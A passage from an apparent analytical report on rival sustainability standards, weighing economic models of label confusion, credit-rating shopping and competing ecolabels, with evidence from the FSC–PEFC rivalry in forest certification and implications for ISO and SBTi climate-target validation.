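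The effect on the environment depends on how much each firm cuts under the lenient rule. If each of the original 40 firms cuts 10 tonnes under the strict rule, the total is 400 tonnes. With 80 firms under the lenient rule, the total rises to 480 tonnes if each cuts 6, but falls to 320 if each cuts 4. Because the number of firms doubles, the total falls only if each firm cuts less than half as much as it would under the strict rule. The lenient rule may fairly easily achieve half, since firms tend to make their cheapest cuts first and can often get more than half the reduction for half the money.

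But the example assumes that buyers keep paying 40 for a label that is now worth less. If they learn that labelled firms now cut 6 tonnes instead of 10, and reduce what they pay in proportion, to 24, only 48 firms certify and the total is 288 tonnes instead of 480. The lenient rule would then have to deliver about 71% of the strict rule's benefit per firm to match the original 400 tonnes. Better-informed buyers lower the total here because they know what the average label is worth but still cannot identify a strict one and reward it.

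### Labels that buyers cannot rank

Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010), in *Label Confusion*, modelled buyers in roughly this position. A shopper who doesn't know how demanding a label is has to judge the label and the product together. A low-emission label on a small hybrid suggests that the car is clean, while the same label on a large SUV suggests that the test was easy. The economists call this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke that he didn't want to join any club that would accept him. The effect does the most harm when a firm with a bad reputation has improved, because buyers are then most likely to doubt the label.

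In the simplest version of the model, a product's quality and the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing a label, the buyer estimates both at 0.5. A label raises the estimate of the product's quality to 0.67 and lowers the estimate of the standard to 0.33. If buyers always knew the standard, their estimates of a labelled product's quality would average 0.75 across the possible standards. Uncertainty about the standard therefore reduces the label's average effect on estimated quality by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17.

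Adding labels makes each one less informative. If buyers cannot rank them, they can tell from a label only that the product met the easiest standard on offer, even if it met the hardest. Under the same assumptions, the buyer's estimate for a labelled product is 0.63 with two labels, 0.57 with five and 0.54 with ten. With enough labels it approaches 0.5, the buyer's estimate if there were no labels at all. The estimate for an unlabelled product falls much faster, to about 0.08 with ten labels, so firms may still pay for a label, but only to avoid looking like the worst in the market.

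Harbaugh and colleagues' model shows why a firm would get little credit for choosing a strict standard. It takes the standards as fixed, so it cannot show whether rivals would keep loosening their rules. The finding about credit also depends on buyers not knowing which standard is stricter. If they know that an industry runs one label and an environmental group the other, they can guess which is harder to get. They are also less uncertain if one label is "focal", meaning that they expect every firm that can get it to have it. They may then suspect that a firm with another label failed to get the expected one. SBTi may have this role among large companies because it is the usual benchmark.

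There is good evidence that shoppers are confused about some labels. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) cites a Dutch study in which the share of people who understood what a label required, among those who recognised it, ranged from 9% to 91% depending on the label. In the paper's own model, however, making it easier for consumers to learn what labels mean can increase total environmental damage, because firms set their prices differently when more of their customers are informed.

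Harbaugh and colleagues say that their model suits consumer goods better than raw materials, whose buyers have strong reasons to find out what a label means. Similarly, an investment firm with a climate analyst can tell ISO's rules from SBTi's, but that knowledge matters only if somebody uses it. If a bank offers cheaper loans to any company with "an approved net-zero target", its staff may know which approvals are weak and still treat them all alike. NRDC's complaint about Canada describes a similar problem, since the governments presumably have foresters who know the difference between weak and strong standards.

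### Honest raters and inflated ratings

Confusion about labels helps explain why firms shop among standards. Most models of certifier shopping come from finance, where credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A company issuing a bond typically pays for a rating only if it is published, so it can collect opinions from several agencies and buy the one it likes.

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias that investors noticed in 2008 was recent. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that it began because assets had become more complex. In their model, every agency is honest, and its errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice of which rating to publish.

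Suppose, for illustration, that a bond deserves a score of 70, and each of two agencies is equally likely to score it too high or too low by the same amount. If the issuer publishes the higher score, it will be too high three times out of four. For a simple bond, where the agencies err by 2 points, the published score averages 71. For a complex one, where they err by 10, it averages 75, and a third agency would raise that to 77.5. More complexity and more agencies both increase the bias, even though no agency has lowered its standards.

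The closest parallel in climate work is Scope 3. Careful examiners could easily disagree about a firm's estimate of its suppliers' emissions, much more than they would about the firm's own gas bills, and ISO's draft lets the firm choose the examiner.

### When the rater has a reason to lie

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, drop the assumption that agencies are honest. An agency announces its fee, privately learns whether a bond looks good or bad, and proposes a rating, which the issuer can buy or decline. The issuer never buys a bad rating, because it would only lower the bond's price, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. Some investors understand this, while others, called trusting investors in the model, take ratings at face value.

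If a highly rated bond defaults and the agency had privately thought it bad, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates a rating when

$$\text{fee} > e \times p \times \rho$$

where *e* is the probability that its private assessment is right, *p* is the probability that a bad bond defaults, and *ρ* is the value of the future business it would lose. Suppose these are 90%, 20% and $50 million. The expected cost of lying is then $9 million, and a $5 million fee is not worth it. If an economic boom cuts the default risk to 5%, the expected cost drops to $2.25 million and the same fee is enough. A larger share of trusting investors works in the same direction, because a good rating is then worth more to the issuer, which will pay more for it.

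Competition matters mainly because it gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. If one agency gives a bond a bad report, the other may not, and the issuer can leave the bad report unpublished. For this reason, a market with one honest agency does better in the model than a market with two honest ones, even though two opinions contain more information. When agencies inflate their ratings, investors would be better off with no ratings at all, whether there is one agency or two.

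Bolton and colleagues make a strong case against shopping for ratings, but it is much less clear that competition makes agencies lie. An agency with a rival can charge only for what a second good rating adds, so it gains less from each lie, but it probably also has less future business to lose. In the two-period version of their model, these effects cancel out, so an agency inflates its ratings whenever it values present profits more than future ones, with or without a rival. Two honest agencies also do better than a single dishonest one.

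Both problems depend on the issuer's power to reject a rating without paying for it. In the model, if issuers had to pay in advance, agencies would have no reason to inflate ratings, and if agencies also had to publish every rating, issuers could not shop. In Wang and Xu's model (*Race to the Top*, 2015), competition increases inflation when issuers request and pay for ratings, but reduces it when agencies may publish unsolicited ratings.

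### Whether the strict body loosens its rules

None of these models includes a standard-setter that rewrites its rules in response to a rival. Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels*, supply one. In their model an environmental group sets its standard to get the largest total improvement, and an industry body sets its own to get the largest total profit for firms. Buyers understand both labels perfectly. With firms' costs spread evenly over a range, the results are as follows (higher numbers mean stricter standards):

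| | Environmental group's standard | Firms certified | Industry's standard | Firms certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's label | 9.0 | 16% | – | – |
| Only the industry label | – | – | 2.2 | 43% |
| Both labels | 9.0 | 8% | 1.5 | 42% |

The industry body loosens its standard because the firms with the lowest costs have gone to the stricter label, leaving it to serve the rest. The environmental group loses nearly half its firms but keeps its standard unchanged. The total improvement is the same as under the group's label alone, because the many small gains under the industry label exactly offset the loss.

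Under other assumptions, the industry label can do harm even though nobody is confused. In one simulation, buyers pay generously for small improvements but little extra for large ones. The environmental group responds by loosening its standard, yet its share of firms still falls from 80% to 20%. This is the closest any of these models comes to a strict body giving way to a lenient rival. In other simulations, the group tightens its standard instead. Whether it loosens or tightens depends on how firms' costs are distributed and what buyers will pay for, and a standard-setter may know neither.

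### What approval is worth and what strictness costs

A label can be valuable for market access even if it doesn't raise the price. Counsell told Mehta that it had proved impossible to get a higher price for FSC wood, but Pierre Ibisch, a German conservation scientist who studied certified logging in Russia, told her that companies there wanted the label to get into the European market. A firm that wants a label only for access is more likely to shop for a lenient certifier, because it gains nothing by exceeding what it needs to get in.

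NRDC reports that Canadian logging companies opposed FSC's plans to protect large intact forests because they would lose access to timber, and that some let their FSC certificates expire.

A firm can announce a steep climate target today and pay for the cuts years later, or never. Version 1.3.1 of SBTi's standard included no check on results, so a cynical firm could get the strict approval without paying for the cuts and had little reason to look for an easier standard. Version 2.0 adds duties that make strict approval more expensive, so better enforcement may lead more firms to shop for an easier standard.

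### How much the certifier needs the client

FSC leaves audits to more than 80 competing certifiers, and the audited companies pay them. Walter Smith, a former auditor, told Mehta that he doesn't think certifiers are openly biased, but that the pressure to get and keep clients can lead to bias. He had also learned that large companies may take legal action against a certifier that threatens to suspend them. Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, replied that the controls work and that FSC had suspended more than 3,600 certificates since 2018. It is unclear whether that number is high or low without a count of the certificates that deserved suspension.

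A certifier also depends more on large clients than on small ones. Bolton and colleagues report that the US financial regulator examined a sample of subprime mortgage securities and found that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals. A rating agency that offended one of them could lose a large part of its income. SBTi's validation subsidiary, by contrast, has so many clients that it could lose almost any one of them without serious harm, and no rival validator competes with it under SBTi's rules. Any commercial pressure on SBTi is more likely to come from the prospect of many firms leaving together for ISO.

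### Reputation as a safeguard

The main objection to this argument is that a certifier has only its credibility to sell. If investors stop believing its approvals, firms will stop paying for them, so a certifier that wants to keep earning fees will be careful about its decisions. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* takes this objection furthest, with a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains because issuers can withhold ratings they dislike, but Cole and Cooley focus on a different problem, regulators' reliance on ratings.

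The objection can hold for a single false approval. If a certifier charged SBTi's older combined fee of $14,500 and had a hypothetical $50 million of future business at stake, a false approval would pay only if the chance of losing that business were below about 1 in 3,400. A certifier with many small clients would therefore be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. Routinely asking fewer questions is more tempting, because it could attract hundreds of clients without any single approval having to look dishonest.

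After the mortgage crisis, rating agencies also argued that concern for their reputation kept their ratings accurate. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument with a formal model in *Rating the raters*. They found that reputation is enough only if a sufficiently large share of an agency's income comes from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise, an agency may spend years building a reputation for accuracy and then exploit it by selling inflated ratings.

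Reputation also keeps certifiers strict only if people can see failures and trace them to the certifier. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the rating agency had lied. They admit that this is "somewhat extreme", even though bonds are a favourable case because a default is public and has a date. In forestry, a satellite image of a clear-cut doesn't prove that an auditor was lax, since FSC's rules allow clear-cutting in many northern forests. If the auditor was lax, the scandal damages the FSC label, which more than 80 certifiers share, so the certifier at fault suffers only part of the harm.

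The link between a failure and the certifier is even weaker for climate targets. If a firm misses its 2030 target, that is little evidence against the validator that approved it, because the validator confirmed only that the target met the criteria. A net-zero target for 2050 may fail long after the people who approved it have retired.

Outsiders can shorten the wait by examining approvals as they are issued, as NewClimate Institute did with Shein's. Their criticism can damage a validator's reputation within months, if it has one. There is no outside certifier to blame when a firm uses its own staff to check its claim, as ISO's draft allows.

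## The case that rival standards raise the bar or sort firms by ambition

Supporters of rival standards assume better-informed buyers. If retailers and investors know which approval is harder to get, and value it more, a firm loses standing with them by taking the easier one. Some argue that a lenient standard has to become stricter before important buyers will accept it. Others argue that it can stay lenient and still do good, because it brings in firms that would otherwise do nothing.

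### How rivalry could push a lenient standard upwards

The idea of ratcheting up draws heavily on forestry. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) begins with the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, where governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention and leading environmental groups turned to labels instead. No law required anyone to follow the new rules, so they mattered only if the market accepted them. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) describes FSC and industry and landowner schemes as competing for "legitimacy" in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden.

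Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, treats forestry as a case of "ratcheting standards", the idea that open comparison between rival schemes puts pressure on the weaker ones to improve. Suppose an industry association launches a lenient label, and campaigners publicly compare it with the strict one and point out that nobody from outside inspects the forests. A retailer that had planned to accept the lenient label now risks protests outside its shops, so it tells its suppliers that the label is not enough. Because the association's members wanted the label in order to sell to that retailer, the association brings in outside inspectors. Campaigners then move on to the next gap, perhaps the size of clear-cuts.

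Fischer, Aguilar and colleagues (2005) report in *Forest Certification* that corporations and campaign groups drove the demand for certified wood in the United States and Europe. Companies such as Home Depot and the British firm B&Q had committed to work towards dealing in it, and firms that encourage certification probably do so mostly for marketing and to protect their image. This is a good reply to the worry about confused consumers, because the buyers here are not ordinary shoppers. A retailer with a buying department can compare two standards, and it risks its reputation if it picks the wrong one.

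But the pressure lasts only until the retailer is satisfied. An industry body has to be only strict enough for the retailer to accept it, which may be well short of the strict standard. It will probably deal first with problems that campaigners can easily photograph, such as clear-cuts, and leave less visible ones, such as hurried audits, for later. Two standards can also converge because the strict one has softened, so a shrinking gap alone does not show ratcheting.

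*Social Labeling by Competing NGOs*, by Heyes and Martin, models competition between campaign groups' labels. Competition produces a "race to the top" as long as the number of labelling groups is fixed, but standards fall again when new groups can enter with their own labels. Even so, in many settings Heyes and Martin find too many labels, each stricter than it should be.

### Why a weak applicant may need a tough certifier

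A firm might also choose a strict certifier without any pressure from campaigners. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study people who need outside approval for something they want others to adopt, such as a technical standard, a security or an academic paper. Certifiers who sympathise less with the applicant are less likely to approve, but their approval persuades more people.

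In the model, users gain *a* + *b* + *c* from adopting the product. Everyone knows its basic appeal, *a*. Only the certifier learns its hidden quality, *b*. The applicant can add concessions, *c*, such as cheaper licences. The certifier approves when

$$a + b + c + \alpha\pi \ge 0$$

where *π* is the applicant's profit and *α* is the weight that the certifier gives it. A certifier with a high *α* will approve some products that are bad for users. Users don't see *b*, but they know *α*, so they can work out how good an approved product is on average.

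To put invented numbers on this, let hidden quality be equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and 50.

| Known appeal | Concession | Certifier must reject hidden quality below | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No minimum | 100% |
| −20 | 0 | −10 | 60% |
| −40 | 0 | 30 | 20% |
| −40 | 10 | 10 | 40% |

Users would adopt the first product without any certification, so its owner can choose the most lenient certifier available. They would adopt the second only if approved products average at least 20 in hidden quality, which requires a certifier that rejects everything below −10. The third needs a much tougher certifier and will probably fail, unless its owner makes a concession to users, which doubles the chance of approval.

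Applicants in this model still shop for leniency, each picking the most lenient certifier that users will believe. Where users' scepticism limits that choice, users only break even on average. Lerner and Tirole also find that regulating the choice of certifier cannot improve the outcome for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation worsens it for attractive ones.

For climate targets, the model suggests that a company with a trusted record could have its own staff check its claim, as ISO's draft allows, while an oil company would need the strictest certifier. Approval from a strict certifier is therefore poor evidence of ambition, because the firm may have sought it to make up for a bad reputation. This holds only if users know how strict each certifier is. If investors find every approval equally convincing, even the weakest applicant can go to the most lenient certifier.

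Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the model on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing, electronics and telecoms. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to technology owners, giving one point each for features such as an all-corporate membership or approval by simple majority. Bodies that required owners to license their patents free of charge averaged 0.6, and the others averaged 1.6. Friendlier bodies also tended to work in more mature fields, where people presumably need less convincing about a technology. Both results fit the model, although a field's maturity is only a rough proxy for a particular product's appeal.

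The fit was looser where a body had few competitors, as Chiao and colleagues had predicted. When there are only a few certifiers, a friendly one may have to demand large concessions for users to believe it, and a tough one may ask for little in order to attract strong applicants. Corporate net-zero targets have only a handful of standard-setters, so the simple pattern may not hold there.

### Different standards for different firms

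A strict standard will exclude most of an industry, but one that most firms can meet may achieve very little. Fischer, Aguilar and colleagues list FSC's demanding requirements as a weakness because they limit who can take part. The sorting argument is that having two standards avoids this trade-off, because ambitious firms choose the strict one and others choose the lenient one instead of nothing.

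A Forbes column summarised by the forestry news site Timberbiz goes further, arguing that competition helps fix mistakes in standards sooner. It says landowners have different values and constraints, so a single definition of responsible forestry would suit many of them badly. It cites estimates by Brooks Mendell and Amanda Hamsley Lang that Oregon could lose more than 31,000 jobs if FSC's rules were applied across the state, and adds that countries with weaker rules might supply the missing timber. But those estimates assume that every owner would follow FSC. If FSC were the only label but remained voluntary, many owners would go without one and carry on logging as before. The job estimates leave out these owners, who are the ones that matter for the sorting argument.

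The invented example from the pessimistic case can also show how firms sort between labels. The cost of the strict label runs evenly from 0 to 100 across 100 firms, the lenient label costs each firm half as much, and 40 firms certify when the strict label is the only one. Buyers can now tell the labels apart, and pay 40 for the strict one and 25 for the lenient one. A firm with a strict-label cost of 20 earns 20 from the strict label and would earn 15 from the lenient one, so it keeps the strict label. A firm with a strict-label cost of 36 would earn 4 from the strict label and 7 from the lenient one, so it switches to the lenient label. A firm with a strict-label cost of 46 would have lost money on the strict label, but it earns 2 from the lenient one.

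Thirty firms choose the strict label and 20 choose the lenient one. Of those 20, ten switched from the strict label and ten had no label before. If each firm with the strict label cuts 10 tonnes and each firm with the lenient label cuts 6, total cuts rise from 400 tonnes to 420. If each firm with the lenient label cuts only 4, the total falls to 380.

In this example, the lenient label must deliver half the strict cut to break even, because it attracts one newcomer for every defector. The ratio of newcomers to defectors depends on how many firms have costs just below 40 and how many have costs just above. The table varies those numbers and keeps everything else the same.

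| Firms that trade down | Firms that join | Strict label alone | Both labels, lenient cut of 6 | Both labels, lenient cut of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 350 tonnes | 420 | 380 |
| 10 | 10 | 400 tonnes | 420 | 380 |
| 15 | 5 | 450 tonnes | 420 | 380 |

Even the weaker lenient label helps if it could attract many firms that would otherwise go uncertified. But if many firms could leave the stricter standard for a lenient label, even the better one does harm, although nobody has misled the buyers.

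The effect of a lenient label also depends on what buyers pay for small improvements. If they pay strictly by results, at 4 for every tonne cut, a lenient label that cuts 4 tonnes is worth 16. No firm wants it, because any firm that could profit from it would earn more from the strict one. The lenient label attracts clients only if it is worth more than 20, so it must cut more than 5 tonnes. In the original version of the example, with equal numbers of newcomers and defectors, a lenient label also has to cut more than 5 tonnes to raise the total. Buyers who pay by results would therefore drive out a harmful label without a regulator. At a price of 25, they overpay for 4 tonnes, which allows the harmful label to keep its clients.

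Ratcheting changes the total again. Suppose that campaigners persuade buyers to pay less than 20 for the lenient label. Its sponsor loses every client and tightens the rules. Meeting them now costs three-quarters as much as meeting the strict standard and delivers 8 tonnes, for which buyers pay 33. Twelve firms switch down from the strict label, but each gives up only 2 tonnes. Only four new firms join, and the total is 408 tonnes. Ratcheting and sorting therefore work against each other to some extent. Moving a lenient standard closer to the strict one reduces the damage when firms switch to it, but also shuts out some of the firms it was meant to bring in.

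### When a second label helps

Fischer and Lyon's model of competing labels, in which an industry label joins an environmental group's, works in much the same way. They divide the effect of the second label into the change in what the strict label requires, the improvement lost when firms switch to the industry label, and the improvement gained from firms that newly join. In their case with evenly spread costs, where the strict standard and the total improvement stay the same, about 7 of every 100 firms switch, and each gives up about 7.5 units of improvement. Another 35 firms join and contribute about 1.5 units each. The loss and the gain are each about 54 units. Roughly five new firms are needed to offset each one that switches, because the industry label requires only a sixth as much as the strict one.

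When Fischer and Lyon clustered firms' costs more closely and kept the same formula for what buyers pay, the industry label helped only if most firms found improvement expensive and a few found it cheap. In that case, an environmental group on its own must either set a strict standard and certify only the few, or relax the standard so the rest can qualify and get less from the firms that could do more. Adding an industry label covers the high-cost majority. If most firms can improve cheaply, the group's label would have covered them anyway, and the industry label mainly lets them do less.

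A rival label can reduce total improvement even if the strict body doesn't loosen its standard. In one simulation, the environmental group certified 53% of firms when it had the only label. It tightened its standard when the industry label arrived, but it lost two-thirds of its share and the total improvement fell. In another simulation, where buyers paid less for small improvements, the group again tightened its standard and its share fell from 16% to 5%, but the total improvement rose. Whenever the group loosened its standard, the total fell.

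Fischer and Lyon suggest that the effect of a second label may change as an industry matures. At first only a few specialists know how to improve cheaply, so a second label is useful. As their methods spread, firms that could now meet the strict standard can use the second label to avoid it, and merging the labels would be better. Most companies probably still find it expensive to cut their suppliers' emissions, which would put corporate climate targets at the early stage. The comparison is loose, though, because firms in the model pay for real improvements, while a company can have a climate target approved long before it pays for the cuts.

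A practitioner who disagrees with Lyon argues in Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels* that nonprofit labels may be stricter but don't always have the greatest impact. The simulations are consistent with that, but they offer little support for leaving labeling to the market. Fischer and Lyon conclude that governments cannot rely on competition to produce the right labels, even when consumers understand them perfectly.

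### Labels with several tiers

An environmental group could try to keep both kinds of firm by adding a lower tier to its own label, as green-building labels do with silver, gold and platinum. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, modeled this with two types of firm, one that can improve cheaply and one that cannot. If each body may offer only one standard, competition can still be better for the environment than the group's label alone, but only when the two types have very different costs and most firms are high-cost. If each body may offer several tiers, competition is always worse for the environment than the group's label alone.

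The reason is that firms prefer a moderate standard to the strictest one they could survive. In this model, a firm's most profitable standard is half the highest it could bear. Suppose that low-cost firms could bear a standard of 20 and high-cost firms one of 8. With no rival, the group could ask the low-cost firms for as much as 20. Once the industry body offers a tier at 10, all of them move there, and the group cannot win them back with anything stricter. Competition raises the lower tier. Without a rival, the industry body would set it below 4 so that basic products don't compete too closely with premium ones, but the group can offer the high-cost firms a tier at 4, which they prefer. Both bodies end up offering the same two tiers, at 10 and 4.

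The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), finds that this outcome holds even if new producers can enter the market. It is the strongest theoretical result against the sorting argument, because nobody in the model is confused or dishonest. Yet Fischer and Lyon call it counterintuitive in the 2016 version, since environmental groups seem to maintain stricter standards than industry would like. The mismatch may exist because their models leave out campaigning. A real environmental group can attack the industry label, as a coalition did in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement against SFI in 2005, and so reduce its value. The ratcheting argument depends on this kind of pressure.

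In the model, the two bodies could also do better by agreeing on a stricter upper tier and a more lenient lower one. There is always such an agreement that raises profits without harming the environment.

### The points in dispute

Both sides accept that some firms will switch to an easier standard when one appears. They disagree about how the audience will react, which other firms will sign up and what the stricter standard-setter will do.

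The audience has to know the difference between two approvals and act on it. In the invented example with a lenient cut of 6 tonnes, the total is 420 tonnes if buyers pay 40 and 25, compared with 288 if they know what the average label is worth but cannot pick out a strict one. For climate targets, a survey would have to show that investors lend on better terms to companies with the stricter approval, or refuse to accept the weaker one. Finding that investors are well informed about ISO and SBTi would not be enough.

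Newcomers and defectors are hard to count because classifying a firm depends on what it would have done without the second standard. A company that makes its first climate claim under ISO's rules in 2028 looks like a newcomer, but without those rules it might have gone to SBTi a year later. A company that leaves SBTi for ISO looks like a defector, but it may have been about to drop its target altogether. The number of newcomers needed to offset each defector also rises quickly as the lenient standard gets weaker. If the lenient standard delivers only a fifth as much per firm as the strict one, it takes four newcomers to offset one defector.

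Whether the strict body keeps its standard strict may depend on how it is funded. In Fischer and Lyon's 2014 model, grants, donations or membership dues pay for the labels, so the environmental group can lose nearly half its firms without losing income. SBTi's validation subsidiary charges companies for each target it assesses, so losing the same share of firms would immediately reduce its income.

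## Forest certification: evidence from rival labels

FSC and the American timber industry's SFI have been rivals since the mid-1990s, which provides a long record of how forest owners and the labels behaved. In 1999, European forestry associations founded a third body, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC sets a meta-standard, a benchmark that national organisations' own rules must meet to be endorsed. It has endorsed SFI, which now accounts for about half of PEFC's certified area, so the main contest is between FSC and PEFC.

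The areas and certificate counts in the table come from FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and PEFC's December 2025 statistics (2025). The other rows follow *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025).

| | FSC | PEFC, including SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental groups and allies | European forestry associations |
| Rules | 10 principles and 57 criteria, as a worldwide minimum | National standards that meet a common benchmark |
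| Who votes | Environmental, social and economic chambers, each split between North and South | National bodies and international members, many of them close to industry |
| Certified forest | 171 million hectares | 296 million hectares, 145 million of them under SFI |
| Certificates for firms that process or trade the wood | 68,037 | 13,977 |

FSC covers much less forest than PEFC but has nearly five times as many certificates among firms that handle wood, which suggests that those firms value its label more.

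Both labels ban illegal logging and the conversion of natural forest, and both rely on outside auditors. FSC has stricter rules on the auditors' independence, according to Dröge and colleagues. Defenders of PEFC's design usually argue that national rules can fit local forests and owners better than a single global list. The risk is that a national body sets rules that only describe what its industry already does. PEFC may also be close to the schemes it judges. Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World’s Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* reported in May 2026 that PEFC was working with Laos's forestry department on a national scheme that they hoped PEFC would endorse in 2027.

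Many forests carry both labels. FSC and PEFC jointly estimated the overlap at about 95 million hectares in mid-2020, according to BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC*. For 2024, Textile Exchange, a nonprofit that tracks the clothing industry's fibre sources, put FSC at 3.9% of the world's forests, PEFC at 7.3% and the overlap at 1.5%. On those figures, nearly two-fifths of FSC-certified forest also carries the PEFC label. An owner with both labels has to meet the stricter rule on every point, so it can't take advantage of more lenient PEFC rules unless it gives up FSC.

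### Did forests move to the easier label?

FSC's certified area grew by an average of 18% a year from 2000 to 2013, then by only 1.7% a year until 2019, when it stood at 200 million hectares. In *Seeing the trees for the forest*, Depoorter and Marx (2022) compiled these figures from FSC's reports and archived websites to find out why growth had stalled even as more governments endorsed the label. Stalled growth in a strict label, when a more lenient one is available, looks like the start of a race to the bottom.

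At the country level, however, the FSC-certified area grew in 31 countries from 2013 to 2019, stayed level in 30, fluctuated in 11 and fell in 11. In 12 of the countries where it grew or stayed level, FSC already covered at least 45% of the forest and had little room to expand. Many poorer countries with large forests had neither label, so PEFC can't have taken those forests from FSC.

South Korea is the clearest case of forests changing labels. The area certified by FSC there fell from almost 400,000 hectares before 2018 to about 36,000 by late 2019, after six of its eight certified forest managers left. PEFC arrived in 2019 and certified 450,000 hectares, none of which carried FSC's label. Depoorter and Marx checked the certificates and found that most of the managers that left FSC were public agencies that then chose PEFC.

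The evidence from China is less direct, because Depoorter and Marx traced individual forests in South Korea but not in China. FSC's certified area in China fell from 3.4 million hectares to about 1 million in 2015 and 2016, just as PEFC entered the country and certified about 6 million. Depoorter and Marx infer that large state owners may have switched. In Austria, FSC lost about 4,500 hectares after the country developed its own scheme, which PEFC endorsed.

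FSC lost about 2.8 million hectares in these three countries, or 1.4% of its 2019 area. Switching does happen, but on this evidence it is too small to explain the slowdown, even if all of that area went to PEFC. Canada and the United States matter more because they held a third of FSC's area, and its area stopped growing in both around 2015. Depoorter and Marx think competition from PEFC might explain this in Canada. In the United States, PEFC's area stopped growing too, which suggests weak demand for any label.

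The reasons for switching are also uncertain. South Korea's timber law accepts either label as proof that imported wood is legal, so the government already treated them as equivalent for that purpose. Its forest agencies may have wanted easier rules, as the pessimists would expect. But PEFC's certification may have been cheaper, or PEFC may have lobbied more effectively. Depoorter and Marx mention all three possibilities and cannot choose between them.

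Some forest owners have also moved toward FSC, the stricter label. PEFC covered nearly all of Finland's forest in the early 2000s, when FSC was almost absent. FSC began to grow there in 2012 and reached about 7% by 2019, mostly in forests that also kept PEFC. In Chile, PEFC once covered three to four times as much forest as FSC, but by 2019 FSC covered more. Owners who add FSC to PEFC presumably have buyers who distinguish between the two labels.

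France and Austria better support the idea that labels sort owners. Small private owners hold about three-quarters of the forest in each country. In 2019, PEFC covered 30% of French forest and 83% of Austrian forest, compared with 0.2% and 0.01% for FSC. Hardly any of the PEFC owners can have left FSC, since FSC never had much forest there. They are newcomers in the terms of the earlier example, and their forest, about 9 million hectares across the two countries today, covers more land than that of the known defectors. But they improve the total only if PEFC changed how they manage their land, rather than certifying what they were already doing.

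### A stricter rule on intact forests

A change in FSC's rules allows a sharper test than comparing national totals, which mixes the effect of strict rules with everything else that happens in a country. In 2014, FSC adopted a rule requiring firms to preserve at least 80% of any "intact forest landscape", a large area of forest still in its natural state, within their certified land. In *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (2024), Isman and her co-authors compared Russian logging concessions that contained such forest with concessions that did not. Both groups faced the same economy and government, but the new rule was costly only for the first.

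After the change, concessions with intact forest became less likely than those without it to join FSC or stay in it. This is good evidence that a demanding rule drives firms away, and it fits NRDC's account of Canadian companies that let their certificates expire. It doesn't show that the Russian firms went to PEFC, since they could also have gone without a label. Some signs suggested that the rule helped preserve intact forest on certified land, although Isman and her co-authors found no drop in tree cover loss there.

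More recent totals are hard to interpret. FSC's certified area fell from 226 million hectares in mid-2021 to 171 million in 2025, despite growing by 7.4% in 2025. Most of the fall probably reflects Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which FSC blocked trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus. PEFC's area also shrank, from 320 million hectares in 2019 to 296 million in 2025, and its list of certified countries no longer includes Russia or Belarus.

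Total certified area can also obscure a switch between labels. The German state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of state forest from FSC, which cut Germany's share of forest under the stricter labels by almost 4 percentage points in 2024, according to *Indicator sustainable forestry* from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). If that forest already had PEFC's label, PEFC's area would not have grown, even though Hesse would have switched from a strict label to a lenient one.

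### Companies that FSC expelled

A harder test of a lenient label is whether it accepts firms that the strict one has expelled. FSC cut ties with the Indonesian paper company Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) in 2007 and with the Austrian timber company Holzindustrie Schweighofer (now HS Timber Group) in 2017. Both were on PEFC's list of international stakeholder members in December 2025, APP under the name of its Indonesian company Purinusa Ekapersada.

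PEFC's international members vote in its general assembly, so companies that FSC had expelled now have a say in how its rival is run. In that respect their membership is more surprising than a certificate would be, although it doesn't prove that either company's forests or mills would pass a PEFC audit. A supporter of PEFC could answer that a company is more likely to improve inside a scheme than outside all of them. That would be persuasive if PEFC had set conditions for joining that dealt with the conduct for which FSC expelled them.

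Expulsion from FSC does little harm to a company whose customers will accept PEFC's label instead. This also weakens FSC's threat to expel other companies, so a rival can weaken a strict label's enforcement without taking many of its members.

### Did FSC loosen its rules?

The division of stringency into range, detail and required performance comes from Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020), who used it to study how American forest certification schemes changed between 2008 and 2016. According to Depoorter and Marx, the study showed that FSC's rules came to require higher performance and became more prescriptive, meaning that more of them were mandatory and set definite thresholds.

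This is strong evidence against the second claim in the race-to-the-bottom argument, at least for the United States. SFI had competed with FSC there for well over a decade, backed by the timber industry. If rivalry forces a strict body to loosen its standard, FSC should have loosened its own there. FSC also stayed strict without shrinking, since Depoorter and Marx found no fall in its US certified area over the same period. It tightened its standard again with the 2014 rule on intact forests, even though it stood to lose members.

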